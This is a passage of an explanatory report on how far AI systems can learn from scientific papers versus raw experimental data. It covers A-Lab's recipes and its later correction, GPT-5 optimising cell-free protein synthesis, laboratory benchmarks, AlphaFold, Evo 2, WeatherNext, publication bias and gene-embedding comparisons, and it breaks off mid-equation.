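In one screen for genes that control the response to an inflammatory signal, AssayFormer had tested 300 genes and found 24 hits after three rounds. Its next 100 genes included 11 hits when it could see these results, and 7 when the researchers hid them. The 11 hits also came from a wider range of biological pathways.

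In the combined system, a language model picks the first three batches and AssayFormer picks the other seven. On the 20 test screens, Gemini 3.1 Pro alone found 24.6% of the hits and AssayFormer alone found 23.2%, while the combination found 27.7% after testing about 5% of the genes. Gemini did best in the early rounds but then levelled off, while AssayFormer started more slowly and kept improving. The combination thus starts with knowledge that comes largely from papers, when it has few results to learn from, then relies on experiments as results build up.

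The gain of about three points over Gemini alone is modest, and AssayFormer had nearly matched Gemini mostly by learning from past experiments. AssayFormer also improved steadily as Edwards and colleagues gave it more screens to learn from, with no clear sign of levelling off. If laboratories share more of their screens, a language model's head start may become less valuable. But AssayFormer also uses an encoded version of each screen's written description, and it found fewer hits without it.

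## What do papers contribute to planning experiments and writing protocols?

The gene-screening agents only had to name genes, because a laboratory had already decided how to run each screen. Most experiments have no ready-made procedure, so a researcher has to choose an assay (a test that measures the effect of interest), controls, materials, quantities and an order of operations, and has to fix the plan when something fails. Papers help much more with some of these steps than with others.

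### What methods sections leave out

| Step | What a paper usually states | What often stays in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an assay | Which test the researchers used | Which other tests they tried and dropped |
| Controls | The comparison groups | Quick checks from setting up the experiment |
| Materials | Names, and often suppliers | Impurities, differences between batches, type of container |
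| Quantities | Final amounts, temperatures and times | How far each can vary before the experiment fails |
| Order of operations | The main steps in sequence | Hand technique, such as how to grind a powder |
| Repair | Very little | Failed attempts and what fixed them |

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent cancer papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that none of the 193 was described completely enough for the team to design a protocol from the paper alone. The team asked the original researchers for the missing details, but for about a third of the experiments the researchers were no help or did not reply.

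A replication has to match the original experiment closely, so it needs more detail than a new experiment that only has to work. An agent planning a new experiment could fill many gaps in a paper with standard practice. But an agent that only reads papers can't write to the authors for missing details, as the replication team could.

Chemistry papers have similar gaps. *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights* (Sun and David, 2024) describes a check of 100 paragraphs that software had classified as solid-state synthesis, in which chemists mix powders and heat them until they react. Thirty of the paragraphs did not list all the starting materials and products, so even an expert could not have reconstructed the reaction from the paragraph alone. Some of the missing information may have been elsewhere in the same papers.

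Other details rarely appear in papers. Chemists told Sun and David that some compounds are easier to make in winter than in summer, that calcium carbonate can form different crystals in a metal container than in a plastic one, and that the way someone grinds a powder can affect how well a battery material performs. Chemists also said that a publishable recipe often takes 10 to 30 attempts. The paper normally reports only the last one, so readers don't learn how to recover from the earlier failures.

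### From an outline to instructions a robot can follow

Robin only outlined each experiment, and people wrote the protocols. Coscientist, an earlier system from Carnegie Mellon University, went further, but with simpler chemistry. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, Boiko and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to plan two standard reactions that join carbon-based molecules and to write the code for a liquid-handling robot to run them.

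The model searched the web for reaction conditions and calculated the volumes. Its first program used the wrong name for a command to the robot's heater-shaker, a device that came out after GPT-4's training data ended. The model then searched the robot's documentation and corrected the program, which ran. Chemical analysis found each reaction's intended product.

The chemistry literature could not have fixed that error, because papers don't list a robot's commands. Coscientist needed to read a manual at run time. The reactions are so well known that GPT-4 must have learned a good deal about them in training. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, count Coscientist as evidence that such a system is feasible. That doesn't show that it can run unattended or on a large scale.

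### A-Lab's recipes from published syntheses

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) provides counts of what published procedures contributed at A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. The researchers gave the lab 57 compounds to make, mostly ones that calculations predicted would be stable. None was in the data used to train the algorithms that proposed its recipes. Robots weighed and mixed powders, heated them and measured the products by X-ray diffraction, which identifies a crystal from the way it scatters X-rays.

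A-Lab's first recipes come from models trained on 33,343 procedures that software had extracted from 24,304 publications; it does not look up papers while it works. Szymanski and colleagues give the example of a magnesium nickel phosphate. The first recipe used the most common source of each element. For the second, a model searched the database for the most similar compound with a different set of ingredients. It found a barium magnesium phosphate, and another model replaced the barium ingredient with nickel oxide. Three less similar compounds gave three more recipes. A separate model, trained on published heating data, suggested a temperature for each recipe, and A-Lab used the rounded average, 900 °C, for all five. A chemist might well also start by adapting the recipe for a related compound.

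If none of these recipes turned more than half of the sample into the target, A-Lab switched to active learning, which uses the results so far to choose the next experiment. The algorithm recorded which powders had reacted with each other and used a database of calculated energies to work out how strongly the products would still tend to form the target.

For one target, a calcium iron phosphate, the four recipes based on the literature produced glassy samples containing little of it. At a lower temperature, the ingredients all formed the same two compounds, which left only 8 millielectronvolts per atom to drive the last step. The algorithm tried new combinations of ingredients, and one formed a different intermediate compound that left 77 millielectronvolts per atom for that step. Further heating produced a sample that was 75% target. Every ingredient in the successful combination had already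 appeared in one of the first four recipes, but the algorithm found the combination through experiments.

The corrected results for all 57 targets are:

| Outcome | Targets |
|---|---|
| Made with a recipe from the literature-trained models | 30 |
| Made only after active learning | 6 |
| X-ray evidence inconclusive | 4 |
| Not made | 17 |

Published recipes were tried first on every target, and active learning was then tried on those they had failed to make, so it would be unfair to conclude that the recipes were five times as useful. Active learning made six of those targets and failed to make the other 17. It also raised the yield of three targets that the first recipes had made in small amounts.

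The 30 successes do not show how much the models learned from papers beyond common habits, because A-Lab had no comparison group in which a chemist chose the recipes or in which every recipe used only the most common ingredients. Recipes worked more often when the published compound closely resembled the target. This suggests that the analogies were useful, though targets with close relatives may also be easier to make. Overall, only 30% of the 353 recipes A-Lab tested produced their targets.

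Slow reactions were a problem for 11 of the 17 targets that A-Lab failed to make. Published recipes commonly include standard remedies for this, such as heating the sample to a higher temperature or regrinding and reheating it, but A-Lab's algorithm could not choose either. When the researchers tried these remedies by hand, they made two more of the compounds. The obstacle was therefore the design of the system rather than a lack of information in papers.

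### What the correction changed

A-Lab reported making 41 of 58 target compounds. In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reduced both figures in *Author Correction*, after other scientists questioned the X-ray evidence and whether the materials were new. They removed one compound because the training data had included it by mistake. They reanalysed the other 40 by hand, confirmed 36 and found the evidence for four inconclusive. This lowered the success rate from 71% to 63% (36 of 57).

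The correction also explains that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. This greatly weakens A-Lab's claim to have discovered materials. It matters less for judging the recipes, since the models still had to propose them without having seen a recipe for the target.

*Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review of robotic laboratories, gives the original count. An agent that found the review but not the correction would repeat that count.

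### Habits and exceptions in published recipes

Wenhao Sun helped build the collection of recipes while in the research group that later built A-Lab. Sun and David now argue that models trained on the collection learn how chemists usually make materials, which may not be the best way.

The main example is YBCO, a superconductor made of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen. About 80% of the published recipes in the collection use barium carbonate as the source of barium. It reacts slowly, and chemists often have to grind and bake the mixture several times. With barium peroxide, the superconductor forms in about 25 minutes. Chemists have a reason to avoid barium peroxide, which is harder to weigh accurately because some of it changes to carbonate in air. But a model trained on their recipes is unlikely to suggest it at all.

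Heating times have the same problem because chemists often leave samples in the oven overnight for convenience. A model that predicts a long heating time may therefore reflect chemists' schedules more than the time the reaction needs. Sun and David also cite a study of another class of compounds in which an ingredient's popularity was unrelated to whether the reaction succeeded.

A good score at predicting published recipes can therefore be misleading. When one model could suggest up to five sets of ingredients per compound, its suggestions included the published set for 82% of test compounds. This helps find a conventional starting point, but barium peroxide would count as wrong whenever the paper had used barium carbonate.

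Published results can also lead a search to stop too early. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) includes a task to find iron, cobalt and nickel alloys that are hard to demagnetise. The literature points to alloys of about half cobalt and half nickel, and testing the compositions closest to that mixture finds 39 of the best 60 but misses a second group of good alloys with a different composition. By design, agents must find both groups, so following the literature fails the task, though it would work well for a laboratory that needed only one good alloy.

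The papers were more useful when Sun looked for unusual recipes. If a chemist reports common ingredients and a round temperature, the first attempt probably worked, but an odd ingredient or an extra step suggests that the obvious method failed.

One such recipe was for an oxide of strontium, iron and molybdenum. The paper explained that heating all the ingredients together produced an unwanted strontium molybdenum compound, so the chemists combined the strontium and iron first and added the molybdenum later. Sun and colleagues calculated that forming the unwanted compound used up 93% of the energy available for the whole reaction, while forming the strontium and iron compound used 25%. They proposed that powders react two at a time, and that a good recipe avoids early reactions that leave too little energy for the last one. They found 20 more recipes that fitted this idea. Later, in a test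 on 35 known compounds, a robotic laboratory often got better results with recipes based on the idea than with the usual ingredients.

The same idea became the basis of A-Lab's active-learning algorithm. The six compounds credited to active learning therefore also depended partly on papers, because people had worked out the principle by reading them. Sun and David say that explanations like the one in the strontium paper are usually deep in the results section, which their software did not extract. An agent that reads whole papers might find more of these explanations than a model trained on lists of ingredients and temperatures.

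### What changed when GPT-5 gained access to papers

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to make a fluorescent test protein at the lowest cost per gram, and gave the model papers partway through the project. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes six rounds of experiments on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and other ingredients instead of in living cells. GPT-5 chose the ingredients and their amounts, robots made the mixtures, and the results went back to the model.

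In the first round, GPT-5 designed 7,502 mixtures for producing protein, using only what it had learned in training. In the next two rounds, it also had the results so far. Before the fourth round, the researchers gave it internet access and a preprint describing the cheapest known method. Cost and yield then improved sharply. The best mixture in the project cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the preprint method's $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

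OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) emphasises that GPT-5 set the record three rounds after it gained access to a computer, a web browser and relevant papers. But other things changed at the same time:

- GPT-5 could run its own data analysis.
- It received more detailed measurements, including records of robot errors and the results of control samples.
- The researchers had switched to a different DNA template and improved the way they prepared the cell extract.

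Any of these changes could have caused some of the improvement in the fourth round, so the improvement alone doesn't show what the papers contributed. The 40% saving is measured against published figures for the earlier method, so the better DNA and extract may also account for part of it. Repeating the fourth round with the same tools, data and materials but no access to papers would help isolate the papers' contribution.

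Before GPT-5 saw the preprint, it had already suggested several ingredients that were important to the earlier method, including ribose, potassium phosphate and cheaper building blocks for RNA. Those suggestions must have come from its training, perhaps with help from the early results. When some of these ingredients became available in the third round, GPT-5 used them sparingly. It used them more in the fourth, after it had the preprint. Reading may therefore have helped more with deciding how to use ingredients than with suggesting them, though GPT-5 also had better data and more ingredients by the fourth round.

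People dealt with many of the practical problems. In the first round, repeat samples of the same mixture often gave quite different results, and GPT-5 pointed this out in its notes. Ginkgo's staff diluted some of the stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them accurately, and changed others that tended to form solids. These changes reduced the typical variation between repeat samples to 17%, from more than 40% in some early cases. Software also rejected designs that the robots couldn't carry out. It checked every design against the laboratory's own limits on volumes, ingredients and plate layouts, which a paper from another laboratory would not supply.

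### When a model stands in for a laboratory

A laboratory's own records also contain information that a model can't supply from general knowledge. Wan and Zhu (2026) measured this in *TwinLab-Bench* while building simulated laboratories for testing AI agents. They took 63 requests for experiments whose results were already in real laboratories' records and asked DeepSeek-flash, a language model, twice per request to give the results.

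| What the model had | Answers that departed from the record |
|---|---|
| Only a description of the task | 41% |
| The laboratory's own materials as well | 14% |
| The materials, plus tools to search them and run calculations | 2% |

The model had no basis for the specific numbers the laboratory would get unless it was given the laboratory's materials. Even then it copied some numbers wrongly, though the tools removed most of those errors. The test used one inexpensive model on 12 tasks, so a stronger model might do better. It also never gave the model a published paper about the experiment, so it can't show how much of the gap a good methods section would close.

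The finished benchmark, from November 2026, contains 52 tasks and uses the version with tools as its laboratory. An agent receives the notebooks, data and provisional conclusions that a real laboratory had at some point in its work. It can search the web, but not for the source of the task. It then designs experiments within a budget, receives the results and writes a report. An error in any essential part of the report reduces the score for that task to zero. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best average score, 45.0 out of 100, while repeating the experts' steps scored 97.8.

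Ten of the tasks require a procedure that a laboratory could carry out. Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 did best on these, with an average of 40.0. On five troubleshooting tasks, which require the cause of a failure and a method that works, GPT-6.1 Sol did best with 60.0. These groups are too small to rank the models, but the scores suggest that even the newest agents often fail to produce a reliable procedure.

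*SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness in how agents analyze experimental data. The best agent averaged 57.38 out of 100 on 98 tasks without internet access, and one common problem was that agents failed to turn scientific knowledge into a procedure that suited the task. Reading more papers would not necessarily solve this, since the agents often seemed to have the knowledge already.

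A written plan is also an imperfect guide to how well an agent will do in the laboratory. Wan and Zhu had Opus 5.5 write a plan before each run and compared it with what the model then did. The model earned 87% of the available marks for an important decision when the plan stated it in full, and still earned 62% when the plan did not mention it, because the model could respond to what it found. A benchmark that marks only the written protocol would miss decisions made during the run.

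Opus 5.5 scored zero in 16 runs on tasks that needed experiments. The most common cause, in seven runs, was that the model accepted an explanation without testing it against the alternatives. In one task, an assay for sugar in oyster tissue gave readings about 30% too low. The model checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out, but it never tested the one-microlitre sample transfer, which delivered only about 70% of the intended amount.

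## What can AI discover from raw data without papers?

Some of the most successful AI models in science were trained on protein sequences, DNA or weather records, without any text. They are a cleaner test of what AI can learn from measurements than a language model with its search tool switched off, because the language model has already been trained on papers. Human knowledge can still enter these models in other ways, such as through the choice of data.

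### Protein shapes from sequences

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Its amino acid sequence is easy to read from DNA, but its shape is hard to find. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) reports that finding one protein's shape in the laboratory can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Kohli leads the science programme at Google DeepMind, which built AlphaFold to predict shapes by computer.

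AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its sequence and the sequences of related proteins in other species. The related sequences contain clues to the shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often does harm unless the other changes to match, so the two positions tend to vary together across species. The model learned from protein structures that laboratories had already worked out, most of them from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. It predicted where the atoms should be, and training adjusted its parameters to bring the predictions closer to those structures.

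In 2020 AlphaFold 2 came close to atomic accuracy in CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released. Google DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and Kohli reports that over three million scientists have used them. A 2024 version also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. How proteins move and what each one does are still open problems.

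AlphaFold is strong evidence that a model can make a major advance without reading papers, but protein folding suited AI unusually well. Kohli points out that it had a clear, measurable goal and a large stock of examples from decades of laboratory work. Those examples were also researchers' interpretations of raw data. An X-ray experiment produces a pattern of spots, and researchers use their knowledge of chemistry to work out which arrangement of atoms would produce it.

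### Harmful mutations from DNA

Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners, was trained without solved examples. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) trained it on 9.3 trillion bases (the letters of DNA) from organisms of all kinds. Its only task was to predict each base from the ones before it. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and can take in a million bases at once.

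A model trained this way can score a mutation even though nobody has taught it what a disease is. It first computes the log-likelihood of a stretch of DNA, which is the sum

log P(x) = Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where each term is the log of the probability that the model gave to the base that actually came next. It then does the same for the mutated stretch. The score is the difference:

Δ = log P(mutated) − log P(original).

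Suppose the model gives the original base a probability of 0.90 and the mutated base 0.01. In natural logs, that position contributes log 0.01 − log 0.90, or about −4.5, to the mutation's score. The mutation also changes the predictions for the bases after it. If those changes add another −0.5, the score is −5.0. A mutation that fits the surrounding DNA as well as the original base does would score about zero.

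A low score from Evo 2 can indicate that a mutation is harmful, because natural selection tends to remove harmful mutations and so makes them rare in the genomes of living species. Mutations can also be rare for other reasons, so the inference is indirect. The training data contained only one human genome, the standard reference sequence, so most of what Evo 2 learned about human mutations came from other species.

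Brixi and colleagues tested these scores on ClinVar, a database of human mutations that experts have labelled as harmful or harmless. Of the models they compared, Evo 2 ranked first on mutations in DNA that doesn't code for proteins and fourth on single-letter changes in DNA that does. They got a more impressive result by training a second model on labelled mutations in the breast cancer gene BRCA1, with Evo 2's embeddings as its input. It reached an AUC of 0.94 on coding mutations in that gene. The labels were laboratory measurements of what each mutation did to the gene, so this result still came from data, but it required experiments as well as DNA sequences.

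Evo 2 can also write DNA. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) reports that researchers trained the model further on thousands of genomes similar to that of ΦX174, a small phage. They then tested 285 of its designs, and 16 produced phages that reproduced and slowed the growth of the target bacteria. That success rate of about 6% is useful when a laboratory can test hundreds of designs. No paper had described these phages before.

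### Genome models in 2026

Models that learn from DNA alone are not currently the best at judging human mutations. Ye, Benegas and colleagues (2026) note in *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* that these models still do worse on some tasks than much simpler statistical models of evolution. GPN-Star takes in the genomes of many species, aligned so that matching positions can be compared directly, and a tree showing how the species are related. It beat Evo 2 on tests of both coding and non-coding mutations, with 200 million parameters instead of 40 billion. Training GPN-Star took several days on eight processors, while training Evo 2 took several months on more than 2,000.

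The extra input also came mostly from DNA, since biologists build such alignments and trees largely by comparing sequences. Ye and colleagues' main addition was the theory that species descend from common ancestors and that a position that has stayed the same in many distant relatives probably matters. Evo 2 had to learn this from the sequences, which took a great deal of computing, and it seems to have learned it incompletely.

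Other models learn from DNA paired with measurements from cells, such as how active each gene is. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues report in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* that their model doubled the share of mutations it could identify as changing gene activity, at a setting where 90% of its picks were right. Predicting these changes is a different skill from recognising which mutations cause disease. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the first AlphaGenome was much worse than GPN-Star at picking out harmful non-coding mutations.

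In September 2026, Google DeepMind released predictions for all 9 billion possible single-letter mutations in the human genome, three alternatives at each of about three billion positions (Kahn, 2026, *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions*). The literature could cover only a tiny part of that list, and no laboratory could test most of it soon, so scientists will have to judge the predictions by the small share they can check.

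### Hurricanes from weather records

Weather predictions can be tested quickly. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model that starts from the current state of the global atmosphere, predicts the next state, and repeats this to forecast up to 15 days ahead. The developers trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and on expert-compiled records of almost 5,000 storms. It learned to predict the general weather and each storm's path, strength and wind pattern. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models.

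The model has also done well in the 2026 hurricane season. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compares Google DeepMind's forecasts with the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to September 6. DeepMind's five-day forecasts of storm paths were up to 30% better. Its forecasts of strength were about as good as the official ones, and a program that blends several models and corrects their biases did better than both. Before Hurricane Isaias hit the western Florida Panhandle in early October, the DeepMind model had forecast from the start that the storm would head there, while conventional models first pointed to southeastern Louisiana, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026).

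The 30% figure somewhat overstates the model's advantage over human forecasters, because the forecasters also try to keep their forecasts steady. Officials use these forecasts to decide on evacuations, so the center changes them gradually and accepts some loss of accuracy. The DeepMind model's early forecasts for Hurricane Lowell jumped around much more than the center's. The figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who co-wrote *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), the research paper on the model. His role in the paper is a minor concern, since anyone can compare public forecasts with a storm's actual path.

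An AI model trained on weather data can still forecast poorly. Lowry reports that last season the European weather centre's AI model was very good at predicting storms' paths but worse at predicting their strength than a simple average of past storms.

A model can also make good forecasts without providing an explanation. WeatherNext works with points 28 kilometres apart, far too coarse to show the core of a hurricane in detail, and its developers say they don't fully understand how it predicts a storm's strength so well. Known physics may have helped through the training data. Global records of the atmosphere usually come from fitting a physics-based weather model to readings from satellites, balloons and ground stations, so equations that people wrote fill the gaps between the measurements.

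### Laws from measurements

Symbolic regression is a way to get a readable formula from data. Suppose a dropped ball falls 4.9 metres in one second, 19.6 in two, 44.1 in three and 78.4 in four. A program might first try d = at, where d is distance, t is time and a is a constant. The least-squares value of a is about 16.3, which gives an average error of more than 10 metres. If the program then tries d = at², setting a to 4.9 fits every point.

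Real measurements contain errors, and a long enough formula can fit the errors too. Programs therefore look for a formula with a low value of

error + λ × complexity,

where complexity might be the number of symbols and λ sets the penalty for each. Many programs search by making random changes to a set of formulas, fitting the constants in each and keeping the best.

The designers do part of the work before the search begins. In this example, they chose to record time and distance and allowed the program to use powers. Units can narrow the search even more. The time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth depends on its length, in metres, and the strength of gravity, in metres per second squared. The only way to combine these into a number of seconds is √(length/gravity), multiplied by a constant. A program restricted to formulas with consistent units only has to find the constant, which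 is about 6.28 for small swings.

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on 30 years of data on the movements of the Sun, planets and large moons. The network learned to predict each body's acceleration by learning a force between every pair of bodies and a mass for each one, since the researchers had not given it the masses. They then used symbolic regression to find a formula for the forces it had learned. The formula was equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

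The researchers also designed the system to assume Newton's second and third laws of motion, and that the law of force is the same in every place and direction. The positions came from a NASA service that calculates orbits by fitting a gravitational model to observations, so the law of gravity had already shaped the data. The researchers also knew the right answer, as did the developers who tested their literature-based programs on Swanson's fish oil hypothesis. Finding the form of the law and the masses together is still impressive, but Newton had to work out the laws of motion as well.

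### What people still supply

| System | Data that people chose | What counted as success | How the results got their meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Sequences and solved structures | A close match to the laboratory structure | Biologists work out what a shape does |
| Evo 2 | Genomes, with extra weight on genes | Predicting the next base, then matching expert labels or measurements | Researchers match patterns in the model to known parts of genomes |
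| WeatherNext | Atmospheric data and expert storm records | Small errors in path, strength and winds | Forecasters turn predictions into warnings |
| Lemos and colleagues' system | Positions of bodies in the solar system | Accurate accelerations and a short formula | Researchers recognise Newton's law |

The choice of training data can limit what a model learns. For safety reasons, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. The trained model's scores did not correlate with how well mutated proteins from human viruses worked, although they did correlate for human and bacterial proteins.

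Naming a result also takes knowledge from outside the data. Brixi and colleagues used a second program to break Evo 2's internal activity into separate patterns. One pattern, feature 19746, was strongly active wherever phage DNA had inserted itself into a bacterial genome. They identified it by comparing it with existing labels for such regions, which they could not have done without earlier research on phages. The pattern was also active in some unlabelled places that contained genes typical of phages, so it may help to find regions that the labels miss.

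Language models can bring this kind of knowledge to a dataset, so it is hard to say they work from data alone. In *Data-driven Discovery with Large Generative Models*, Majumder, Surana and colleagues (2024) gave a GPT-4 agent survey data and asked about the link between body weight and time preference, meaning how much people value the present over the future. The agent picked out two columns, DISSAVED and SAMESAVE, which recorded whether people had drawn down their savings or left them unchanged. The numbers in those columns have no obvious connection with time preference, so the agent had to infer one from the column names and descriptions, and from what GPT-4 had learned in training.

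Mathematics is the clearest case in which a system can check a result without human text, because a proof checker such as Lean can verify the proof. A model can therefore try many proofs and learn from the ones that pass. However, the models that write these proofs generally learned from text first, including mathematics papers, and people wrote most of the definitions and basic theorems that the proofs use.

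### What published data leave out

Raw laboratory measurements can be better training data than published measurements of the same kind of experiment, because scientists tend to publish what worked, which is called publication bias. Suppose chemists try recipe A ten times and it works nine times, and try recipe B three times and it works every time. If they publish only successes, the literature will contain nine reports of A and three of B. A model that learns from these reports will favour A, although B has the better record so far. Without the failures, the model can't learn how often each recipe works.

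Chemists at Haverford College in Pennsylvania trained a model on failed experiments as well as successful ones (Raccuglia, Elbert and colleagues, 2016). Physics Today's *Machine learning algorithm creates successful chemical reactions from failed experiments* (2016) describes how they assembled data from nearly 4,000 attempts to make crystalline materials, including many failures that they had to copy from old, unpublished notes. The model learned to predict whether a reaction would work, and the chemists used it to choose conditions for ingredients that were not in the data. ChemistryViews reports that 89% of the model's reactions succeeded, compared with 78% of those that experienced chemists chose.

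The comparison doesn't show how much of the 11-point gap came from training on failures. To measure that, the researchers would have needed a second model trained only on successes, and it is hard to train a model to tell success from failure with examples of only one. The chemists also scored high, at 78%, so they evidently knew a lot that helped them avoid bad conditions.

Laboratory notebooks are also biased, because people chose the experiments in them. *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) reports that in one family of materials, 17% of the available amines, a type of organic ingredient, appeared in 79% of the reported compounds. In the notebooks, chemists also kept returning to the same reaction conditions. The team then ran 548 experiments with randomly chosen ingredients and conditions, and found that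 popular choices worked no better than unpopular ones. Models trained on this small random set made better predictions than models trained on a larger set of experiments that people had chosen. Including failures is therefore only part of the remedy, because someone also has to run experiments that chemists would normally skip.

A model can learn little beyond these habits. In *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, Beker, Roszak and colleagues (2022) collected more than 10,000 published examples of Suzuki coupling, a common way to join two carbon-based molecules. They trained several kinds of model to predict the best solvent and base for each reaction. None did significantly better than choosing whatever chemists used most often. The researchers suggest that this was due to chemists' preferences, the availability of chemicals and the lack of negative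 results.

A team with some of the same members then ran new experiments. In *Closed-loop optimization of general reaction conditions for heteroaryl Suzuki-Miyaura coupling* (2022), Angello and colleagues had a model choose the reactions and a robot run them, to find one set of conditions that would work for many different molecules. The set they found gave twice the average yield of a widely used standard method. This was an easier problem than predicting the best conditions for each reaction, so the two studies don't directly compare learning from papers with learning from measurements. But the second study had results for both good and bad conditions that could be compared with each other, which the published examples lacked.

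Companies now use the same argument to raise money for laboratories. Periodic Labs is building automated laboratories to supply data to its AI, and said at its launch in 2025 that these laboratories would produce valuable negative results that scientists seldom publish. The chemistry studies make the idea plausible but don't show that this company's data will lead to better models. Other scientists may not benefit, because a company that sees its failed experiments as a competitive advantage has a reason to keep them private. The Haverford team, by contrast, put its reactions in a public database, and Raber reports in *Haverford College Researchers Mine Failed Experiments to Predict New Synthetic Materials Reactions* that the team hoped other scientists would add their own failures.

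## When text and data are compared on the same task, which predicts better?

AlphaFold, Evo 2 and WeatherNext learned a great deal from measurements, but they were not tested against models that had learned the same tasks from text. Genes allow a direct comparison, because nearly every human gene that codes for a protein has both papers about it and measurements of its activity. BioDiscoveryAgent used both together. Researchers can also turn each into an embedding, feed each embedding to the same simple program and compare the predictions. The usual tasks are to predict what a gene does and how a cell will respond when the gene is switched off.

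### From a description or a cell to an embedding

GenePT, which Yiqun Chen and James Zou introduced in 2023, represents genes using text. It takes a short summary of each gene from a database at the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) and turns it into an embedding with an OpenAI model. Genes with similar summaries get similar embeddings. In *Language-guided biology*, Zou (2025) gives the example of CD24, whose summary mentions multiple sclerosis, the development of the nervous system and binding to a type of enzyme. The method needs no laboratory data or new training, and it improves as text models do. *GenePT Revisited* found that newer embedding models raised its scores by 1% to 17%.

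Geneformer and scGPT learn from single-cell RNA sequencing measurements, which count the RNA copies a cell has made from each gene and so show how active the gene is. Geneformer turns each cell's counts into a list of genes ranked by activity and learns to predict genes hidden from the list. *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* reports that it was trained on 27.4 million human cells. scGPT sorts the counts into levels instead of ranking them, and was trained on 33 million cells. Both models learn an embedding for each gene that reflects which other genes tend to be active alongside it.

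An embedding is useful only once a predictor has learned to use it. Suppose a laboratory has switched off genes A, B and C in turn and measured how the activity of another gene, X, changed, but has not tested gene D. The embeddings in this example are made up and have two numbers each, while real ones have hundreds or thousands.

| Gene switched off | Change in X | Text embedding | Expression embedding |
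|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.20, 0.70) |
| B | −1.6 | (0.80, 0.30) | (0.90, 0.10) |
| C | +0.4 | (0.10, 0.90) | (0.80, 0.30) |
| D | Not tested | (0.85, 0.20) | (0.85, 0.20) |

A simple predictor finds the two tested genes closest to D and averages their results. With the text embeddings these are A and B, so it predicts −1.8. With the expression embeddings they are B and C, so it predicts −0.6. If the true change is −1.5, the error is 0.3 with the text embeddings and 0.9 with the expression embeddings. Averaging all three results, which requires no embedding, gives about −1.1, an error of 0.4. The expression embedding therefore does worse here than no embedding at all, which also happens in real tests.

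### GenePT against models of the cell

Zou's lecture compares GenePT with three other models on six sets of experiments. Each score is the correlation between predicted and measured gene activity after researchers disturbed a gene that the predictor had not seen, so a perfect prediction would score 1. GEARS is a deep-learning model that also uses Gene Ontology, a curated set of labels for what genes do.

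| Experiments | GenePT | scGPT | Geneformer | GEARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norman | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Replogle, K562 cells | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Replogle, RPE1 cells | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Adamson | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Dixit | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.29 | – |
| Wessels | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 | – |

GenePT came first on all six, though it led scGPT by just 0.01 to 0.07 on all but the Dixit data. The two cell models had identical, very low scores there, which may reflect something odd about that dataset or how the models handled it.

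GenePT had a clearer lead at predicting whether two genes share a function. On pairs whose relationship did not appear in the descriptions, it reached an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.66 for Geneformer and 0.67 for Gene2vec, an older gene embedding. Zou is one of GenePT's creators. More fundamentally, the table doesn't show how well a plain average would have done.

### Averages that are hard to beat

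Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) made that comparison in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They tested five models trained on cells, including scGPT and Geneformer, and two other deep-learning systems, one of them GEARS.

In the first task, the models had to predict what happens when two genes are made more active at once, given the effect of each gene alone. A simple baseline added the two individual effects together, and every deep model had a substantially larger error than this sum. The sum can't predict surprising interactions between genes, so the researchers tested those cases separately. No deep model did better on them than a baseline that always predicted no change.

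The second task, predicting the effect of a gene that the model had never seen disturbed, is closer to the example with gene D. Here the researchers used a linear model,

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b.

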